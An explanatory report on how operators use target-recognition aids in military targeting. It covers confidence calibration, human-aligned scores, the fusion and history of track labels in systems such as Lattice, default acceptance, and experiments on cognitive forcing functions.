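Suppose a well-calibrated aid scores 100 images at 0.9 and another 100 at 0.6. It gets 150 of the 200 right. One analyst working alone gets about 80 of the first group and 55 of the second right. This analyst does best by following the aid every time, so the scores don't affect the decision. Another analyst gets about 80 of the first group and 75 of the second right, perhaps from having served with the vehicles in question. This analyst can get about 165 right by following the aid at 0.9 and ignoring it at 0.6, compared with about 155 alone.

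*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a formula for the most that a person and an aid can achieve together:

d′ of the pair ≤ √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a person or an aid separates targets from everything else. A d′ of zero means guessing. A d′ of 2 means about 84% correct when targets and other objects are equally common and misses are as likely as false alarms. If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 2, the highest d′ they can reach together is 2.83, or about 92% correct under the same conditions.

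The person and the aid can reach that limit only if their errors are independent. If blur and camouflage fool both on the same images, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the best they can do together is about 85%. The formula, applied roughly to the census experiment, gives a limit of 78% for a person with 65% accuracy and a model with 75%, so even with independent errors the workers could have beaten the model by only about three points.

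All of this assumes that the operator must choose between two answers. An analyst who can send a drone for another look can use the score even without information the model lacks, by checking the vehicle scored at 0.6 first. An officer may also decide that 0.6 is too low for a strike. The census workers had no such options, so their results probably understate how much scores can help an analyst with time and another sensor.

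### When a well-calibrated score misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) showed mathematically in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a perfectly calibrated score can still keep a rational person from making the best decisions. Here, "rational" means never becoming less willing to act when the aid's confidence or one's own goes up.

In this invented case, an aid scores 200 detections for "launcher", and an analyst privately judges each one before seeing the score. The cells show how many detections really are launchers.

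| Analyst's own view | Aid's score 0.4 | Aid's score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 24 of 80 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Confident | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The bottom row shows that the score is perfectly calibrated. The analyst's judgment is also informative, since 64% of the objects in the "confident" row are launchers, compared with only 36% in the "doubtful" row. But among the objects the analyst is confident about, those with lower scores from the aid are more often launchers. This could happen if the aid gives low scores to launchers under nets, which the analyst recognizes by the guards and cables around them, while both the aid and the analyst mistake inflatable decoys in the open for launchers.

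If nominating a target is justified only when the chance that it is a launcher exceeds 70%, the best rule when the analyst is confident is to nominate if the aid's score is 0.4 but refuse if it is 0.6. Few people would think of that rule. Someone who nominates at 0.4 will also nominate at 0.6, and only 64% of those nominations will be launchers.

The paper calls a score "aligned" if this reversal never occurs, so that higher confidence from the person or the machine never means a lower chance of being right. The smaller the reversals, the less a sensible person can lose. One way to align a score is to calibrate it separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, a confident analyst would see 0.8 instead of 0.4, and a doubtful one would see 0.3.

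For the remedy to work, the analyst must record a judgment before seeing the aid's score, but a target recognition aid usually shows its box on the image from the start. The remedy also requires past cases with known answers for each level of confidence.

The paper cites a finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated scores than with calibrated ones. If operators react too weakly to a true 0.8, showing 0.9 may move them to the right decision. But an inflated score is dangerous when several people use the same number. The next officer may take the 0.9 literally, and software may use it to sort targets.

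### A card game with 703 players

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) have since tested alignment directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile, and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their answer. Each point was worth £0.12.

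The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three groups of about 100 players. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the worst-aligned group, among piles with the same AI score, players tended to see fewer red cards from the piles that contained more of them. The largest reversal in that group was 20 percentage points, the same as in the launcher example, compared with 6 in the best-aligned group.

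Among players whose first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the right color. But these groups saw different cards, which may explain part of the gain. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because it played with the same kinds of piles and the same misleading samples as the worst-aligned group. For this group, the researchers had adjusted the AI's scores by multicalibration, using results from 302 other players. The adjustment cut the largest reversal to 12 points and improved players' final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that improvement was strong for players whose first guess was right but weak for the others.

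A gain of 2 points is small, but the correction was only partial, and the researchers expect more from finer adjustments. The players also had only 24 rounds to learn how far to trust the AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no predictions, perfect alignment can be used to learn more efficiently how best to combine the two confidences. An operator who uses an aid for months might therefore benefit more than the card players did, provided someone tells the operator which detections were right.

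Alignment is also hard to maintain because a person's confidence changes with their expectations. In another experiment that Bryant summarizes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When they had no reason to expect an enemy, they were less confident even in their correct decisions to engage one. An intelligence warning could therefore change what a soldier means by "confident."

The aid's score can also change operators' confidence in their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers drifted towards the confidence the AI displayed. For some, this brought their confidence closer to their real accuracy. When it made their calibration worse, it was usually by making them overconfident, and they then rejected correct advice more often and made more errors. A highly confident aid can therefore produce under-reliance as well as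 over-reliance. A correction based on how analysts judged images before they had the aid may also no longer fit once they have worked with it for a while.

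## Classification history over time and across sensors

A score such as "launcher 0.7" describes one image. An operator following a vehicle on video usually sees a label for the whole track, which the software may have built from hundreds of frames and more than one sensor. The screen usually shows only the latest result, so the operator may have no way to tell if the label was "fuel truck" a minute ago or if another unit has changed it since.

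### How a track collects labels

A track doesn't need a class label. *A Rich Semantic Model of Track as a Foundation for Sharing Beliefs* (Hayes-Roth and Blais, 2007) lists position and velocity among a track's typical contents. When a classifier labels each observation, the software has to turn many labels into one. It can keep the newest label, take the most common one over the last second or so, or treat every frame as evidence and combine the scores.

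MathWorks' *Introduction to Class Fusion and Classification-Aided Tracking* simulates two detectors, one confident about cars and trucks and the other about pedestrians and bicycles. By the end of the simulation, their combined scores assign a probability of 100% to the correct class for every object.

Labels can also affect which tracks exist. The software described in MathWorks' *Track-Oriented Multi-Hypothesis Tracker* treats a new track as tentative until it has enough detections, but confirms it immediately if a detection already has a known class. Rubble that a classifier mistakes for a launcher could therefore become a confirmed track after one frame, while a real launcher with no label would need more detections.

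### Ten frames at 0.7

Suppose a detector scores ten successive frames of a vehicle at 0.7 for "launcher", and that launchers and other vehicles were equally likely beforehand. A score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. Since the starting odds were even, each frame on its own makes a launcher about 2.33 times as likely as another kind of vehicle.

If the ten frames are independent pieces of evidence, the software can multiply these ratios:

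odds = (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^10 ≈ 4,784 to 1

Starting from even odds, ten frames that each favor a classification by 7 to 3 give it a combined probability of 99.98% if their evidence is independent, but only 70% if they all repeat the same evidence. Most real cases fall in between.

| Independent looks in the ten frames | Odds for "launcher" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
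| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 4,784 to 1 | 99.98% |

At 30 frames a second, ten frames last a third of a second. The angle, the light and the camera hardly change in that time, and the gaps in the classifier's training stay the same. If a crane's folded boom looks like a missile tube in the first frame, it will look like one in the tenth. Ten such frames therefore belong near the top of the table, while ten pictures taken from different sides over an hour belong lower down, though not at the bottom, because the same classifier judged them all.

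The independence assumption matters even more when launchers are rare. If there are 20 other vehicles for every launcher, treating the frames as independent still gives a probability of about 99.6% that the vehicle is a launcher. If the frames repeat one another, the probability is about 10%.

Software can avoid overcounting repeated evidence by averaging it across frames instead of multiplying it, so ten frames that each give a probability of 0.7 still give 0.7 together. However, ten truly different views of the target would also stay at 0.7. Developers can avoid guessing how much the frames repeat each other by calibrating whole tracks as well as single frames. If only 90% of past track labels with a combined probability of 99.98% were right, the display should show 90%.

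### One report counted twice

A second sensor can add new evidence. If a camera and a radar each give a probability of 0.7 for "launcher" and their errors are independent, the combined odds are 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Independence is easier to defend for two different sensors than for successive video frames, since darkness can make a camera ineffective without affecting a radar. An inflatable decoy with a reflective coating might still look like a launcher on both.

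If the second report instead comes from a neighboring unit that watched the same drone video and entered "launcher, 0.7" on a shared map, the probability should stay at 70%. Software that counts the report as new evidence also calculates 84% here. With scores of 0.9, double counting raises the probability from 90% to 98.8%.

The error grows if systems pass their conclusions back and forth. Suppose system A sends its 70% estimate to system B, which has no evidence of its own and sends the estimate back. A counts the reply as independent evidence and raises its estimate to 84%. If B returns that figure too, A reaches 97%, and after a third exchange it reaches 99.9%, even though the only evidence is still the original report.

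To prevent this, each report has to include its origin so that the software can recognize a copy. Project Q, which develops tactical map software, includes a field that links a detection to its source sensor. The field would have to stay with the report through every transfer. If the neighboring unit's report gives only the unit's name, the software cannot connect it to the drone.

### Labels that persist, flicker or move to another vehicle

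Accumulated evidence can keep an old label in place after the picture changes. Suppose ten frames of our vehicle under its camouflage net each favor "launcher" over "fuel truck" at 0.7. If the vehicle then leaves the net and each new frame favors "fuel truck" at 0.7, the software needs ten new frames just to return to even odds. After ten minutes under the net, it would need ten minutes of contrary video.

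Developers can reduce this delay by giving older evidence less weight, but if the weight drops too fast, the label flickers. If the display uses only the latest frame, the label of a vehicle whose scores hover around 0.5 might change several times a second. Requiring a new label to lead for a full second before the display switches to it would stop most of the flicker, but it would also delay every real change by a second and make a near-tie look settled.

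Tracks can also swap objects. Suppose a launcher and a bus drive under a bridge together, and the tracker matches each to the other's track when they come out. The bus now has the label "launcher", at odds of 4,784 to 1. Even if the detector recognizes the bus at 0.7 in every new frame, the wrong label will lead for the first nine frames. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* treats this as a risk of losing "custody" of an identification, which is more likely when evidence is sparse or delayed. The suspected renumbering of the airliner's track on the *Vincennes* would have had a similar effect.

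Some trackers use class labels to keep tracks from swapping between objects, a method called classification-aided tracking. They are less likely to match a detection labeled "bus" to a track labeled "launcher". This helps when the labels are right, but it can make the evidence circular. If the tracker rejects detections that disagree with a track's label, the track collects mostly detections that agree with it, and the label looks better supported than it is. A record of the rejected detections would show the operator what the tracker had left out.

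### When a person corrects the label

If an analyst recognizes the fuel truck and corrects its label, the classifier may change it back to "launcher" on the next frame. Lattice, software from the US defense company Anduril that combines data from sensors and vehicles in a shared map, prevents this. According to Anduril's documentation page *Override entity components*, a user can override the machine's value, and every computer in the network reapplies the override whenever the machine's data changes. The original value remains at its source.

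If two corrections conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. Both people and automated services can make corrections, and Lattice keeps the source of only the most recent correction to each field. Suppose one analyst changes "launcher" to "fuel truck" and another changes it back three minutes later. The correction record would show only the second analyst's name, with no sign that the first had disagreed.

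Sensors can overwrite one another in the same way. Project Q's *Entity Merge & Synchronization* describes another system in which the latest value replaces earlier ones. It warns developers not to let two sources write the same field, because the result would then depend on clock accuracy and the order in which messages arrive. It advises keeping the sources as separate entries and combining them at a higher level, which also preserves their disagreement.

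Protecting an analyst's correction can also keep a wrong label in place. If the fuel truck later swaps tracks with a launcher, the analyst's "fuel truck" label stays on the track, which now follows the launcher. The better the software protects the correction from new machine labels, the longer this mistake lasts. Lattice keeps some information about how tracks were joined. Anduril's *Entity* lists fields for who or what merged or separated two tracks, and a manual separation generally prevents the software from merging them again.

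In Lattice's documentation, a correction also means that the user is certain. An analyst who thinks the vehicle is probably a fuel truck must either overstate that view or leave the machine's label alone. It would help if the analyst could attach a confidence level to the correction, or a note such as "seen refueling another vehicle at 10:10".

### What a history display could show

Here is an invented history for the same vehicle.

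| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Drone camera | "Launcher", 0.70, in ten frames |
| 10:05 | None | 40-second gap while the vehicle is under a bridge |
| 10:06 | Drone camera | Track resumes as "fuel truck", 0.62 |
| 10:09 | Airborne radar | "Large vehicle", type unknown |
| 10:11 | Analyst A | Changes label to "fuel truck" |
| 10:14 | Analyst B | Changes label to "launcher", citing a neighboring unit |
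| 10:15 | Neighboring unit | Gives its source as the drone camera at 10:02 |

A display that showed only the current result would read "launcher". It might add that a person had confirmed the label, which would make it look even more reliable. The history shows that the label is based on ten frames from before the vehicle went under the bridge, and that a different vehicle may have come out. An officer who saw this would have good reason to watch the video from 10:06 onwards.

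The same information could appear as a graph with a line for each sensor's score, breaks for the gaps, and marks where a person changed the label. Separate lines matter because a combined score can hide a conflict. If the camera gives 0.9 for "launcher" and the radar gives 0.1, the combined probability is 0.5, the same as when both give 0.5. When the scores conflict, one sensor may be picking up a decoy or a different vehicle, and someone needs to find out which. A closer look might settle the label if both scores are 0.5, since neither sensor's data is enough to identify the object.

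### Storing history and showing it

A display can show a target's earlier classifications only if the software stores them, and storing them doesn't guarantee that they are shown. ImpleoTV's list of fields in the VMTI format for drone video, for example, includes a track's start and end times, the algorithm that produced it and a confidence value. It also includes a field called "New Detection Flag / Target History", but the first half of that name suggests that the field records whether a detection is new, not what its earlier labels were.

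The operator may see little of this. The player described in ImpleoTV's *VMTI (MISB 0903.X)* draws boxes and tracks, shows a target's ID when the user points at it, and puts the raw data in a separate window. RidgeRun's *LibMISB*, a software library for the same format, supports boxes, confidence levels and object classes, but it lists no supported fields for tracks. Two displays that receive the same video could therefore show very different histories. Anyone who saves the whole stream could reconstruct the sequence of labels later, but that is more useful to an investigator than to an operator who has to make a decision during the event.

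NATO's standard for exchanging tracks is STANAG 4676. The 2014 edition of its technical document has a chapter on implementing a "lineage class" (NATO, 2014). The name suggests a record of the earlier tracks that a track came from, which would be useful after a merger or a swap. The contents list doesn't show whether the record includes past classification labels. NATO issued a newer edition in March 2022.

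Lattice stores information about a track's current state, including its source, the time of its last measurement, the number of sensor hits and a quality score from 0 to 15. None of these measures how likely the track's label is to be correct. A track can be easy to follow but hard to identify, so an operator who sees a quality score of 15 beside the word "launcher" could mistake it for confidence in the label. The full list of an object's components in Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, a programming library for Lattice, has no component for alternative or earlier labels.

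An older version of Anduril's *Entities overview* states that the service behind the shared map "doesn't provide historical data". Anduril's list of changes, as of November 2026, includes live video and a console for inspecting data, but no history service. Lattice sends an event each time an object changes, so a customer could record these events and build a timeline. Other Anduril products may already do so. Recording has to start early, because Lattice deletes objects when they expire and the documentation instructs developers to remove expired objects from their own displays.

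The current version of Anduril's overview also describes how the software matches a text description of an object's type to a map icon. The recognized descriptions include "possible car" and "possible person", so the map can show some uncertainty. They also include "HIMARS", an American rocket launcher, but not "possible HIMARS". If developers enter that phrase, the map uses a more general icon.

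Some civilian software preserves more of a classification's history. Trapper's *Classification model* describes a system for wildlife photographs that keeps the AI's label, the user's label and the final approved label as separate linked records. If the AI labels a fox as a dog and a biologist corrects it, the system keeps both labels. Wildlife photographs don't need to be classified within a minute, but a targeting system could use the same design, since adding a record takes an analyst no more time than overwriting one.

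Developers may also keep some of the classification history to themselves. Capella Space, a radar-satellite company, gives each aircraft its software detects a final confidence score, adjusted for the object's size and distribution. The model's original score appears only in a diagnostic version of the results. An analyst with the ordinary version can't tell whether a score of 0.8 came from the model or from the adjustment.

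### Pilots who saw confidence change

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, returned to the icing problem from Sarter's earlier experiment on status and command displays. They argued that pilots who know only an aid's overall reliability have trouble deciding whether to follow it in a particular case. Their aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice. One group of pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continually updated information about its confidence.

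Pilots with the updated information stalled less often, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better. The reversals are the most relevant result for target recognition, because the officers in the Navy's simulator studies often held on to their first assessment of a track. A falling score might prompt an analyst to reconsider the label "launcher" before nominating the vehicle as a target.

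However, McGuirl and Sarter's experiment compared changing confidence with a fixed reliability figure. It didn't test whether also showing earlier confidence values helped. Pilots could have gained much of the benefit by looking only at the latest reading. The results therefore strongly support updating the score, but give weaker support for keeping a timeline of it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) similarly argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people using today's AI systems need to adjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources.

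### Change logs and instant replay

A label can change while the operator is looking elsewhere, and people are bad at noticing such changes when they look back, which psychologists call change blindness. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* found considerable change blindness on a naval combat display with only eight objects of interest.

With Navy funding, Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John designed a tool called Change History Explicit (CHEX) for this problem. It automatically detects important changes and lists them in a sortable table. Selecting an entry highlights its aircraft on the map, and selecting an aircraft highlights its entries. In experiments with a naval air-monitoring task, Smallman and St. John compared CHEX with other aids, including visual alerts and an instant replay of what the user had missed. CHEX worked best, both during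 monitoring and after an interruption.

With replay, someone who returns after two minutes has to watch the missed events, even if at high speed, and can overlook a change just as in the live picture. A log records the change as a line of text that stays on the screen. These problems with replay don't directly apply to the history plot on the Navy's TADMUS display, which showed the past of one selected aircraft instead of replaying the whole map.

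Later experiments were less favorable to the log. *Supporting change detection in complex dynamic situations* (2012) pointed out that CHEX had proved effective when detecting changes was the user's only task. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tested it in an air-warfare simulation where participants also had to assess aircraft and protect their ship. Participants with the log missed more changes than those without it when they had these other tasks, and the log helped only when they had no other task.

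Eye tracking in *Supporting dynamic change detection* showed that participants with several tasks spent 2.4% of their time looking at the log, compared with 11.5% for those who only had to detect changes. Those with several tasks made 12.5% of their aircraft selections through the log, compared with 45.5% for the others. These averages are rough because participants varied a great deal. Although participants with several tasks rarely looked at the log, they still performed worse with it, perhaps because they relied on it to catch changes and watched the radar picture less carefully.

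A targeting cell resembles the harder version of the experiment, since its analysts also read messages, check maps and prepare nominations. But neither McGuirl and Sarter nor the change-log researchers tested a history of labels from an image classifier. The aircraft in the simulations changed course or speed, whereas a classifier's label can change when nothing has happened to the vehicle. Such label changes would fill a log with entries that operators would soon learn to ignore.

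### Showing history only when it matters

A permanent history display adds clutter, and it can also fill faster than operators can read it. If 200 tracks each change their label twice a minute, the log receives 400 entries a minute. An automatic filter would reduce that number, but operators would then have to trust the filter. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, warn that using automation to monitor other automation gives people another system to watch.

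The display could keep the history off the main screen until someone selects a track. Analysts reviewing yesterday's video could then read the whole record, while an air-defense crew with a minute to decide could ignore it. But, as with weak detections shown on request, operators have to think to ask for the history, and they would see no reason to if the label stayed at "launcher", even if the software was suppressing flicker between labels.

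A small mark beside the label could supply the reason. It might appear only when a label change has lasted more than a few seconds, when sensors disagree, when a track resumes after a gap, or when one person has reversed another's correction. For the vehicle in the timeline, the mark could read "changed after gap", and selecting it would open the entries from 10:05 onwards. Developers would need to test how often the mark appears on real video, because marking every vehicle would not help operators.

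## Default acceptance and deliberate friction

An operator who opens a vehicle's history may find good reason to doubt its label, but the software's controls affect whether the operator acts on that doubt. If confirming "launcher" takes one click and rejecting it takes six, accepting the label is easier, even though the operator formally decides. Designers can instead add friction, a deliberate extra step that makes it harder to accept a label quickly.

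### How acceptance becomes the easy choice

Patriot's automatic mode was the strictest form of default acceptance, because the system fired unless someone stopped it. Software that requires a person's approval can still favor acceptance. A review form might open with "Confirm" already selected, so that pressing Enter approves the label. Or the form might allow approval with one click but require a corrected label, a reason and a comment for every rejection. Suppose approving takes 2 seconds and rejecting takes 20. An analyst with 100 wrong labels could reject them all in about 33 minutes or approve them all in about three. The developers may have a good reason for requiring corrections, such as collecting training data, but the analyst who finds the mistakes does the extra work.

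Batch approval makes individual errors easy to miss. If 40 labels each have a 95% chance of being right, independently of one another, the chance that all 40 are right is only 13%, so an operator who clicks "select all" will usually approve at least one mistake. A queue has a similar effect if supervisors compare analysts by how many items they clear, because approving is the fastest way to clear an item.

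When a timer runs out, the item may return to the queue, so that silence counts as a no, or move to the next officer, so that silence counts as a yes. In the second case, the next officer may assume that somebody has looked at the item. In Stanley's demonstration of MSS, a person had to nominate the vehicle, but the demonstration didn't show how many steps an analyst needs to reject a wrong box.

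In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked veterinary radiologists to rate the likelihood of 33 possible findings on each X-ray, using sliders preset to 0%. About three quarters of the ratings stayed at 0%. Most of the findings were absent, so many of these ratings were sensible. But the researchers couldn't distinguish a radiologist who was sure that a finding was absent from one who hadn't bothered to move the slider.

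### What an approval click records

The same problem affects every approval. Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 labels, of which 50 are wrong. One studies every image and catches 40 of the mistakes, while the other approves everything without looking. The careless analyst may look more productive, because the log shows 1,000 approvals for that analyst and 960 for the careful one, with identical entries for any label they both approved.

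Approval times help a little in judging whether an analyst checked a label. An approval after half a second is good evidence that the analyst didn't check, but one after 40 seconds could follow a careful look or an unrelated phone call. It would be more informative to record whether the analyst opened the video, or what the analyst thought the object was before seeing the label.

### Four ways to interrupt a quick yes

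Asking for that earlier answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes the operator think before seeing or accepting the machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people seldom evaluate each AI recommendation on its merits, and instead follow or ignore it based on their general impression of how good the AI is. A forcing function is meant to make them evaluate the current recommendation.

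| Step | Intended effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The operator studies the image without the machine's answer in mind, and any disagreement then stands out | The operator clings to a wrong first answer |
| Wait | The operator forms a view during the delay and tests the advice against it | The operator looks at something else |
| Ask for the advice | An operator who requested the advice may read it more carefully | The operator requests it every time out of habit |
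| State a reason | The operator has to find something in the image that supports the label | The operator enters the same phrase every time |

Having analysts answer before they see the software's answer is awkward for a target recognition aid, because hiding the box would remove the help with searching. A designer could keep the box and hide only the label. The analyst would see an outlined vehicle, choose a type, and then see the software's label, such as "launcher". The box would still reveal that the detector had found something of interest.

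### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of the four steps with online workers, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

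There were six conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's suggestions with a short explanation
- the same, plus the AI's confidence when it was uncertain
- suggestions only on request
- suggestions after the participant's own answer, which the participant could then change
- suggestions after a 30-second wait

The researchers recruited 260 people and analyzed the answers of 199. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly picked ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant worked under two conditions, and some of the conditions tested were exploratory designs that the paper doesn't report. The table shows the results for meals where the AI was wrong, grouping the two ordinary AI displays together and the three forcing functions together.

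| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary AI display | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI on what to remove | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing functions therefore reduced over-reliance when people chose what to remove. For the whole replacement, the share who followed the wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. On these meals, people with forcing functions still did much worse than people with no AI. No forcing function was significantly better than the others.

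Across all meals, participants got 35% of the replacements right with ordinary displays, 33% with forcing functions and 17% without AI. If forcing functions helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, they must have made people less accurate when it was right. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that on meals where the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary displays and 67% with forcing functions.

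The paper's abstract states that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the direct comparison supports this only weakly. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing functions as significantly more complex than the ordinary displays (2.95 against 2.64), but the differences in trust and preference were small enough to be chance, and the two kinds of display seemed equally difficult. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did better with systems they trusted and liked less. This might mean that effective designs are unpleasant, but people who catch an AI's mistakes also have good reason to trust it less.

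Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", how much a person enjoys mental effort, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions significantly raised the share of completely right replacements in the half who enjoyed effort more, from 2% to 11%. The rise from 3% to 6% in the other half was not significant. Both halves gained about equally on the easier question of what to remove, so the evidence that forcing functions widen the gap between the two groups is modest. The half that benefited more liked the forcing functions less than the ordinary displays, while the other half had no clear preference.

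### Radiologists who answered first

Studying online workers' decisions about meals is very different from studying a targeting cell. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment came closer in one respect, because its 19 participants were radiologists reading images from their own field, 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

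The AI flagged a finding when its score reached 0.6. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start agreed with 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The flag itself seems to have affected what radiologists reported. Those who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the unflagged findings that scored just below 0.6 and 48% of the flagged findings just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%.

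Answering first therefore weakened the influence of both good and bad AI advice. On findings where experts rarely disagree, the radiologists who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others, but the study had too few people to tell which group did better.

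Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed, they also sought a colleague's opinion less often than radiologists who saw the AI's answer first. Answering first may make the person's own first impression the default instead of the AI's answer. The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists were already giving them more attention.

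### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The radiologists kept their own answers too often, given that the AI was more accurate than they were, but people in a newer experiment gave up good answers. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict first, and half gave their own answer before seeing it. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero.

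In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's verdict were right 52% of the time in the end, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Their unaided answers had not become significantly worse during the experiment, so they must have changed right answers to wrong ones. A user who notices that an AI is always wrong about a yes-or-no question can get the right answer by reversing its verdict. But only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

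The two medical experiments differ in ways that may explain their opposite results. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, while nearly half of the people listening to heart sounds reported none. As the AI got worse, those who answered first lost confidence in their own judgment faster than they lost trust in the AI, and an independent answer protects against the AI's errors only if the person is willing to stand by it.

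Military evidence is scarcer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets switched little more than half as often as 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested.

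This suggests that the cadets paid attention to evidence of reliability. But they were also better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the civilians, and someone who recognizes the aircraft has less reason to switch. Everyone gave their own answer first, so the experiment doesn't show whether that step helped, but it does show that people can answer independently within seconds when the task is simple and the software has already selected the object.

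Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, compared two questions that could serve as forcing functions. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase mental load. Asking both questions seemed to add nothing and may have done harm. In separate interviews, people thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so designers shouldn't choose a forcing function by asking users which they prefer.

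For a targeting display, the equivalent question might be "What are you assuming if this is a launcher?" The Navy's experimental display listed such assumptions for its officers. Having operators supply the assumptions themselves would take longer but would make the step harder to skim.

*Who Does What?*, a survey of the roles people give to language models, cites some research suggesting that forcing functions may even worsen automation bias. Together, these trials don't justify treating a forcing function as a reliable remedy. It seems most likely to help when the operator knows something the aid doesn't and has a reason to use that knowledge.

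### What friction costs

Extra steps take time, though not always as much as designers fear. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray whether or not they answered first. A fixed wait adds more time. A 30-second wait on each of the 145 boxes in the earlier launcher example would add 72 minutes, doubling the analyst's work. The Army's goal of a thousand decisions an hour with 20 people implies 72 seconds per decision, and a 30-second wait would use over 40% of that.

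Friction also makes people reject some correct recommendations. Suppose an aid is correct on 900 of 1,000 labels, and an extra step reduces operators' acceptance of wrong labels from 80% to 60% and of correct labels from 99% to 95%. Operators then accept 20 fewer wrong labels but reject 36 more correct ones. If the aid improves and is correct on 980 labels, the same step prevents only 4 mistaken acceptances and causes about 39 mistaken rejections.

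Whether deliberate friction is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. When an analyst wrongly rejects a launcher in a satellite photograph, someone can often look again, but a wrong acceptance may lead to an attack on a bus. Preventing one such attack could justify ten extra wrong rejections. But a Patriot crew that wrongly rejects a real missile may not have time to correct the mistake.

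The third drawback is habituation, where operators come to confirm by reflex. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, describes an extreme case in Military Times. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982, often stopped with an obscure error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Most of these errors meant nothing, so operators got used to pressing the key dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the software did malfunction, they pressed it again. There were six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

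Operators could also come to click through an "Are you sure?" box on a targeting display by habit. If one label in 100 is wrong, an operator who always answers yes will be right 99 times and see little sign of the mistake. A question that needs a different answer for each image should take longer to become routine than one always answered by pressing P, but a tired analyst can still paste the same reason into every box.

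The experiments were too short to show how quickly this happens. Participants in the meal experiment finished in about 15 minutes, and the heart-sound experiment had only 40 recordings. Fogliato and colleagues do report one sign of change over time. Radiologists who answered first found the AI useful less often than the others did, and the gap grew from under 10 percentage points on the first five images to as much as 30 on the last five. An operator who no longer finds the aid useful may stop reading its answers carefully, which is a different problem from approving everything.

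### Hours, minutes and seconds

When planners have hours, as with a fixed site on a list of deliberate targets, a second analyst can identify the object without seeing the software's label or the first analyst's answer. This divides the answer-first method between two people, so neither has to defend or abandon an earlier view. When planners have only minutes, as with a vehicle that may drive away, they may have time for one question about assumptions and a look at the video.

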